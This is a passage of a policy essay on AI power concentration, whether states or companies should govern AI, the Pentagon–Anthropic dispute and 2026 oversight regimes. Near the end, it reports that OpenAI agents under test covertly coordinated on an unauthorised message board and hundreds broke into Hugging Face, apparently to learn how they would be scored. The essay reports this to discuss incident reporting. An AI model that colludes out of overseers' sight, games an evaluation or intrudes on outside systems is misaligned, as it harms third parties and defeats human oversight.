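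A company would take time to overcome this through wealth alone. 80,000 Hours considers a company that keeps a monopoly on the best AI and grows faster than the rest of the world until it owns nearly everything. A company that started with 1% of world output and grew by 50% a year, while everyone else grew by 3%, would need about 24 years to reach 99%. Governments would have many chances to tax, regulate or seize the company before then, unless it had already captured them. Much faster growth would leave them less time, but the company would then have to build factories and power stations and obtain raw materials faster than any economy has managed.

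These obstacles make it unlikely that a company could overpower its home state soon. They do much less to prevent a government from combining the best AI with the armed force it already has, or company leaders and officials from taking power together. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power, and even an elected government might abuse such control.

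The premise about entrenchment has the least direct evidence, since no ruler has yet had the technology it requires. If machines did all the work and all the fighting, strikes and uprisings would lose most of their force. AI systems could continue to pursue a dictator's aims after his death, and a regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign enemy to overthrow it the way Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge. Researchers have observed the spread of surveillance, which helps a government find its opponents but doesn't make the government permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite work by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance spreading faster and to more countries than experts had generally understood, in democracies as well as dictatorships.

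Rulers who relied on AI would also have to trust it. 80,000 Hours points out that people might hesitate to seize power using systems that could turn on them. Members of the ruling group could also fall out with one another, and each might control some of the AI systems.

Concentrated power could have benefits, but they would all depend on the rulers' continued goodwill, because nobody else could enforce them. Kind rulers might share the enormous wealth AI produced, and rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to imprison critics. 80,000 Hours adds that a single developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety, and that a world under one power would have no great-power wars, though the struggle for that position could make war more likely. Even well-meaning rulers could be wrong about what is good, as the Romans and Victorians were about many things, and there might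 be nobody left with the power to correct them.

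## Why the state should be responsible, and why it may not be trusted

If concentrated power is dangerous whoever holds it, moving it from companies to governments may not help. The usual argument for making states responsible for AI has five premises:

1. Some decisions about a technology impose serious risks, or new terms of life, on everyone.
2. The people affected should have a say in those decisions.
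3. Firms answer mainly to their owners and customers.
4. Only states can bind firms on the public's behalf.
5. States will do so better than the alternatives.

The first three premises imply that someone outside the firms should have authority over them. The last two, which imply that this should be the state, are harder to defend.

### Who should have a say

The first premise needs only a few of AI companies' decisions to affect everyone. Most don't. If a developer changes its chatbot's tone, for example, annoyed users can leave. But Anthropic made a larger decision in April 2026, when it announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. A US defence official later said that Mythos was particularly good at finding and patching weaknesses in software. Attackers could exploit the same weaknesses, so who gets such a model first matters to almost everyone. According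 to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials before it gave outsiders access.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known objection to the second premise. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks that the five of them should vote on it. Being affected by a decision therefore isn't enough to entitle someone to a say in it.

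One reply is that the woman takes nothing from the men she rejects, whereas a company that exposes people to danger does something to them without their consent. The premise is more plausible if it covers only decisions that impose a serious risk, or a condition of life that people can't reasonably avoid. A translator who loses customers to a chatbot would then have no veto over it. Even this narrower premise creates a problem for the rest of the argument, because the people at risk live all over the world and most of them can't vote in the United States.

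### The kindly master

Firms already have reasons to consider the public, including their reputations and the consciences of their staff. If a company's leaders were decent enough to always act well, it might seem unnecessary for anyone else to control them.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Republicanism* (1997), he discusses an enslaved man whose kind master never gives a cruel order and lets him do as he likes. But the master could change his mind tomorrow, and nobody could stop him. Pettit calls it domination when one person has the power to interfere with another at will, whether or not he ever uses it. He concludes that the enslaved man is unfree, however pleasant his life is.

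A hospital that relied on one company's model for its diagnoses and records would be in a milder version of this position. Even if the company had never raised its prices unfairly or withdrawn a service, the hospital's managers would still have reason to avoid criticising it in public and to accept whatever changes it made to the contract.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the master will almost certainly never interfere, they argue, the other man has almost as much freedom as anyone else. Pettit answers that someone who depends on another's goodwill lacks the standing of an equal, even if that goodwill is certain. In AI policy, both views give a reason to limit a company's power in advance, because nobody can predict its conduct over decades. Chief executives leave, investors sell their shares, and a company close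 to bankruptcy may do things it would once have refused to do. Carter and Kramer's view is more useful for setting priorities, though, because it directs attention to the companies most likely to do serious damage.

### Exit, competition and public-benefit companies

Robert Taylor argues in *Exit Left* (2017) that people who care about domination should welcome competitive markets, because somebody who can leave easily isn't at anyone's mercy. This is convincing for a person choosing between chatbots from four closely matched developers, but less so for a hospital that would have to move its records and retrain its staff. Being able to leave also doesn't help people who were never customers. If criminals use a model to break into a bank, the bank's depositors can't protect themselves by switching to another developer.

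Elizabeth Anderson makes a related case about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She thinks many employers govern their workers, because they give orders and punish disobedience while the workers have no say. Sometimes this extends to what workers do in their own time. She rejects the reply that workers can always quit, comparing it to the claim that Mussolini wasn't a dictator because Italians could emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response appears in the same book, thinks competition for staff gives employers good reason to treat workers decently.

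Anderson's argument applies to some customers of AI companies more than others. A developer doesn't govern somebody who asks its chatbot for a recipe, but it comes closer to governing a start-up whose only product runs on its model. The developer writes the rules of use, judges whether the start-up has broken them and can close its account. Anderson lists four ways to protect people who are governed: exit, the rule of law, constitutional rights and a voice in decisions. The start-up has mainly exit, plus any protections in its contract. Courts and legislatures could add more protection without state ownership.

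A company can also change its legal purpose. Anthropic is a Delaware public-benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Directors can then turn down a profitable contract with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Some companies let trustees who own no shares choose directors, and the public then depends on the trustees. These arrangements may lead a company to treat people better, and for longer, but they don't give the public any control. Anthropic also gained many new owners when it listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

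### Harm to others and public money

Two other arguments for state responsibility don't depend on anyone's right to a say.

One is Dafoe's point that developers can profit from risks that other people bear. Those who want less regulation can reply that courts should simply make companies pay for the harm they do, which leaves decisions with the people who know the technology best. This works for harms that a company can afford. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage:

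expected damage = 0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

The release is a bad bargain for society. But if the company is worth $200 billion, it can't pay more than that, however much a court awards:

expected payment = 0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

The owners therefore gain from the release, even under a law that makes them liable for everything. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could pay trillions. So somebody has to set rules for catastrophic risks beforehand. The argument is much weaker for something like a biased hiring tool, where damages and fines can cover the loss. The argument also applies to governments that build dangerous systems themselves, and victims often find it harder to sue a government than a company.

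The other argument for state responsibility is that the public paid for much of the science. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato shows that American public agencies funded much of the research behind the internet, satellite navigation and the iPhone's touchscreen. She argues that private shareholders took most of the reward even though taxpayers took the early risks. She wants governments to keep a share through royalties, equity or conditions on their support. Modern AI partly fits her account, since its methods came from publicly funded universities.

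Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that the agencies weren't trying to create an iPhone, and that combining technologies into a product people wanted to buy was a separate achievement. Other critics add that successful companies already repay the public through taxes. That the agencies didn't plan the iPhone is good evidence against letting officials pick the next winning product. It is a weaker objection to Mazzucato's claim that the state should get a share of the returns, because investors are entitled to their returns even if they invested for the wrong reasons.

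Investors agree their terms beforehand, but governments made most of these grants without asking for a return. The argument would also sometimes give the wrong state a claim. Canadian public money supported Geoffrey Hinton's work on neural networks in Toronto, but the companies that profited most are American. Even a valid claim to money wouldn't give a state authority over the technology. The public would need just as much protection from a dangerous technology that a company had developed entirely with private funds. Mazzucato's argument therefore supports conditions on future grants, and perhaps higher taxes, better than it supports state control over AI.

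### Whether only states can bind firms

Insurers, professional bodies, unions and large customers all restrain companies, and companies make promises of their own. The fourth premise is too strong if it means that no private restraint works. But most private restraints need a court to enforce them. Anthropic's limits on how the American military could use its models rested entirely on the military's contractual promise. The company couldn't see what officials typed into the model or block a forbidden use. If the military had broken its promise, Anthropic could have stopped supplying new models or sued, so even this private limit on a state depended partly on the state's own courts.

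The premise is also false of many host states, which can do little to change what a foreign developer builds.

Jade Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, studied how states and firms have contested such control before. She examined aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, treating each as a "strategic general purpose technology", one with great economic value and serious consequences for national security. Her model describes how the state, firms and researchers interact as a technology emerges, spreads commercially and then becomes disputed. Their interests mostly align in the early stages, when the state needs the firms' technology and both fund research. As the technology matures, the state consistently tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge and products to foreign adversaries.

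Cryptography is an instructive case for whether the state can be trusted. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of software with strong encryption because it wanted to be able to read foreign communications. Companies and researchers fought the controls, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of them. Strong encryption now protects online banking and private messages around the world, so the public benefited from the government's retreat.

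Leung predicted that AI firms would face more legislation and more pressure to serve national defence, that some would willingly sell to the state, and that researchers would lose political influence. She also expected the state's control over AI to grow, with export controls among its main tools. Much of this has happened. But her predictions are broad, and three American technologies are limited evidence for a general pattern. Her predictions are also about what states will do, and a state may gain control of a technology without using it to benefit the public.

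### Reasons to distrust states

The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Officials often understand AI less well than the people they regulate. They can demand information and hire experts, but they may not know which information to demand. A legislature that writes a detailed rule for this year's models may also find that next year's models work differently.

Elected politicians have short horizons too. A minister who faces an election in two years gets little credit for preventing an accident that would happen in ten. Shareholders can in theory take a longer view, since a share's price depends partly on profits far in the future, but they have no similar reason to care about distant harms that fall on other people. Governments sometimes compensate for politicians' short horizons by giving long-term decisions to independent agencies, as many do with interest rates, though this makes those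 decisions less responsive to voters.

National rivalry is harder to fix. A government that fears falling behind China may want fewer safety rules or want the most dangerous systems for itself. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised in an AI strategy to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". Rivalry undermines the idea of the state as a neutral regulator, but it isn't a reason to prefer companies, which also race one another.

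States can also abuse their authority, and AI could make their police and armies more effective. A defender of the fifth premise can reply that a democratic government, unlike a company, is accountable to voters, a legislature and independent judges. In 2026 it became clearer how well judges perform this role.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always forbidden the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets by itself.

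That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable but gave it three days to agree. If it didn't, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

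Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

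Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled almost entirely in its favour. The statute in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing.

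The government's only written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The government didn't dispute this and largely dropped the claim. Either the officials didn't understand the technology or they didn't believe their own justification.

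The second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went the other way. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind this designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority counted this as manipulation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions", but he thought this made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute required malicious intent as well, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

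The majority relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests and on a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Lin had described much the same events as minor. A health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a contractor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that he had no objection. The evidence that Claude was unreliable therefore looks weak, although the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable.

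The two courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the department gave it contracts, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. This explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. An army boot supplier that uses Claude for its payroll, for example, poses no risk to a weapons system.

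Lin's injunction still blocked the broader measures, but the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

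### Who was right

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. If that is accurate, officers might have needed a private company's permission during an operation, much as Ukraine needed Musk's for Starlink coverage near Crimea. Pettit's argument supports the department here, and Katsas's view that noble intentions make no difference is close to Pettit's view of the kindly master.

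But Anthropic was hardly in a position to dominate the Pentagon. It had stated two limits in advance, claimed no right to judge particular operations, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth himself said he had many to choose from. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That argument is slightly too simple, because contractors can build Claude into what they sell to the military, but the department could have dealt with this by writing its requirements into those contracts.

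"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it seems. Officials are the first to decide what the law allows, often in secret, and the law may not cover something that only AI has made practical. A supplier's refusal can then be a useful check, as a soldier's refusal can be during a coup, but it is a weak check when the supplier has competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

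On balance, the department was right that a company shouldn't make military policy, and Anthropic was right that a government shouldn't punish a company for declining to sell on its terms. The courts protected Anthropic only in part. Lin issued a preliminary order in its favour on 26 March, within a month of the ban, but in April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the courts interfering in military supply during an active conflict. Courts may therefore defer most to the government in wartime, when its power is greatest.

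Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Defence Secretary Hegseth must still make written findings that a court can review. Anthropic therefore exaggerates when it warns in its petition that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But the majority excused his failure to give notice beforehand, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

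### Setting terms and holding power

The five premises support the conclusion that the state should set the terms, but not that it should hold the power. A legislature could set the terms by deciding what tests a model must pass before release, or who is liable when it causes harm, while private companies continued to build and run the models. If the state held the power, ministers or generals would control the models directly, or could make a developer do whatever they wanted.

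Pettit's theory gives a reason to care about this difference. He thinks a state can dominate people just as a private master can, unless the people control how it uses its power. Transferring a company's power over the public to a president would therefore leave the public dominated unless it controlled how the president used that power.

In the Anthropic dispute, setting terms would have meant passing a law on when the military may use autonomous weapons or search Americans' data with AI. Such a law would bind Hegseth as well as his suppliers, and companies would have less reason to write their own limits. Hegseth's demand was closer to holding the power, because his department would have had the model and been the first to decide which uses were lawful.

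The line between the two isn't always clear. If a law lets an official exclude anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and almost any safety training counts as manipulation, the official can use the law to control companies case by case. Terms are less likely to become a means of control if they are specific, apply to the government's own use of AI, let companies refuse its business, and are reviewed by somebody the executive can't dismiss. Such review is difficult in military and intelligence work, since the reviewer would need access to uses that neither the public nor the developer can see.

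## Overseeing private developers

A law on AI changes little unless somebody checks whether companies obey it. Oversight has four parts: information about what a company is doing, a standard to compare it with, an independent judge, and a sanction for failure. A restaurant inspection has all four. The inspector can enter the kitchen, the hygiene code sets the maximum fridge temperature, the city pays the inspector, and the city can close the restaurant. If the owner wrote the hygiene code or could dismiss the inspector, the certificate on the door would be much weaker evidence that the kitchen is safe.

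Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The table applies the four-part test to these regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

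| Regime | Information | Standard | Independent judge | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Reports to the company's own board | Companies agree it among themselves | Auditor that the company hires | None of its own |
| EU AI Act | Commission can demand documents and test models | Duties in the law, with details in a voluntary code | European Commission, which can appoint outside experts | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover; withdrawal of the model |
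| New York RAISE Act | Public reports, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | Mostly the company's own published framework | State office and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar reports, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Mostly the company's own published framework | Auditor that the company hires; state authorities | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

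### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a safety accord with four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor will check it again. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

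The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

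President Trump's AI "constitution" has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on a timetable. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December, according to Channel NewsAsia (2026). They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any standards to audit against. Still, the dates make it easier for journalists and legislators to notice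 a company that has done nothing.

A company that breaks a promise might still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI developers. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. If a company advertised an independent audit that never took place, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It would have a much weaker case against a company that openly withdrew from the Accord.

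Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and its other leaders include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so its report is due around the beginning of February. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that it commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models at its first meeting.

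The task force will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The review could improve the weakest part of federal oversight. But the task force only makes recommendations. Trump has also told it to keep America ahead in AI, so the same officials must promote the industry and recommend how to restrain it.

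### The AI Act's powers

The AI Act gives the overseer far more power. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and examine a model through an API or its source code, or appoint independent experts to examine it. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

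The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue could gain $20 million by breaking a rule, and expects regulators to catch it half the time:

expected fine = chance of being caught × fine

The EU's maximum fine of $1.5 billion gives an expected fine of $750 million. New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation gives an expected fine of $500,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and companies also worry about their reputations, so this calculation overstates the EU's deterrent and may understate New York's.

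The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law, but the Commission has to judge its compliance by other means. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American laboratory keeps for its own use.

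A July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. Those powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how boldly it will use them against American companies.

### New York and Illinois

The final text of New York's RAISE Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

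The state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework or making misleading statements about it. But the company decides what level of danger triggers each precaution, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law discourages this slightly by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, that version would have prohibited companies from deploying models that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required outside audits. The final text has neither requirement. It does forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Officials therefore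 have a register of companies and a budget, but no authority to reject a model because it is dangerous.

Illinois restored the audit requirement when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. It was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits will check whether a developer has complied with the law, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes rules on the auditor's access and the publication of results. However, the developer hires the auditor. The audit and framework duties begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

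New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and developers can already register. In October, California, whose law has applied since January, approved a process for validating AI auditors. Crowell & Moring compare this process to the audits in the Accord, which has no such process.

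The federal government may still override some of these laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House called a Utah Republican's frontier AI bill "unfixable", and that the bill failed in the state senate. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws.

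Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January but won't have enough seats to override a presidential veto on their own. Trahan's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to her changes by the end of November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### The information problem

Even a regulator with strong legal powers depends on the developer it oversees. An unreleased AI model runs on the developer's machines, so the developer controls access to it. Many of the people who can test it properly work for developers or may want to. The developer also often designs the tests, knows how hard its staff tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, and chooses which results to describe.

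A regulator with legal authority over a technology can still fail to oversee it properly if it has too little independent knowledge of it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Regulators didn't fully understand a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes, in which 346 people died.

New York is trying to build such knowledge about AI. A new centre at Binghamton University will have 80 researchers to test systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. It starts with $30 million from donors and $25 million from the state university, as EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton* reports. OpenAI planned to spend that combined $55 million on compute about every ten hours in 2026. The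 centre doesn't need to match a developer's spending to find faults in its models, but the RAISE Act's sections on transparency and reporting don't give it the right to examine unreleased models.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which can carry out a series of actions by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

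Details followed on 26 August, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation*. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. On 29 September, Basu relates, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

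Some employees had thus seen a danger months before the public heard of it. Illinois's whistleblower protections, described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), might help such warnings reach officials sooner. A duty to report incidents would have helped less, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, which in this case would have been about 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

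The duty might not have applied. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the RAISE Act involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The secret message board might count as deception, and nobody designed the test to provoke an attack on another company, but a lawyer could argue either way. If a state wants early warnings, it needs a definition that clearly includes incidents like this one, which involve a serious loss of control but limited damage.

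### Company promises

Companies also make safety promises that no law requires. This self-regulation is faster than legislation, since a developer can change its safety rules in a week while a legislature may need years, but the developer can drop those rules just as quickly.

The record of earlier promises is mixed. In 2023 leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites MIT Technology Review's finding that, a year later, they had made progress on testing their models for dangers and on cybersecurity, but less on reporting what their systems could do. FedScoop adds that the companies might have done these things without a pledge. Shortly before Trump took office, only some of the 16 signatories FedScoop asked explicitly said they would keep their commitments.

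Anthropic's safety policy is a harder test because the company had made an expensive promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced this pledge with a policy of not pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The new policy makes a pause least likely when rivals are close, which is when companies have most reason to neglect safety. The change is reasonable in one respect, because if one careful company stops while the others continue, less careful companies may take the lead. But since the policy's promise to pause holds only while competitors are far behind, it can't replace a rule that binds every company.

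Companies sometimes accept real constraints. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios reported at the time. In September, Amodei used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could learn about a problem as it develops instead of six weeks later, which would help with the information problem more than a yearly audit.

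The evaluators' independence would depend on their contracts. Evaluators have little independence if the company can dismiss them and they may not publish or speak to regulators. A law could require companies to give evaluators access and protect them from dismissal. Joint promises between competing developers can break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring.

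### Regulatory capture and the "moat" objection

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Such regulatory capture can happen without bribery if officials hope for a job at a developer, or depend on its experts for so long that they adopt its view of what is dangerous.

The shrinking of New York's bill looks like what capture theory predicts, but Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul also wanted to match California's law. She secured a new oversight office in the same negotiations that lowered the penalties. Proving capture would require evidence that companies got changes officials wouldn't otherwise have made. The Accord is more exposed to capture because the companies will write the standards themselves, although it is voluntary and can't force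 their competitors to follow them.

Ferguson raises a related objection, warning against letting corporations use safety fears to obtain regulations that create a "moat" to keep competitors out. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 25% for one with $20 million.

There is some evidence that regulation can increase market concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it persisted in advertising.

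The GDPR also applies to small companies. AI laws can limit the burden on small companies with a size threshold, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does for online platforms. New York requires only basic information about each model, honest statements about its risks and incident reports from smaller frontier developers. *New York RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) confirms that an ordinary business that buys an AI product has no duties as a developer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads an association of technology companies, says inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most. This is a good argument about AI laws in general, but it is weak against laws that mostly exempt small businesses.

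Thresholds can also exempt the wrong companies. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and almost no revenue could train a dangerous model without the duties of a large developer. Measuring compute has its own problems. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

operations = 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens

Training a model that uses a trillion parameters for each of 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both the European and New York thresholds. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If this one used 5% of them, training would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

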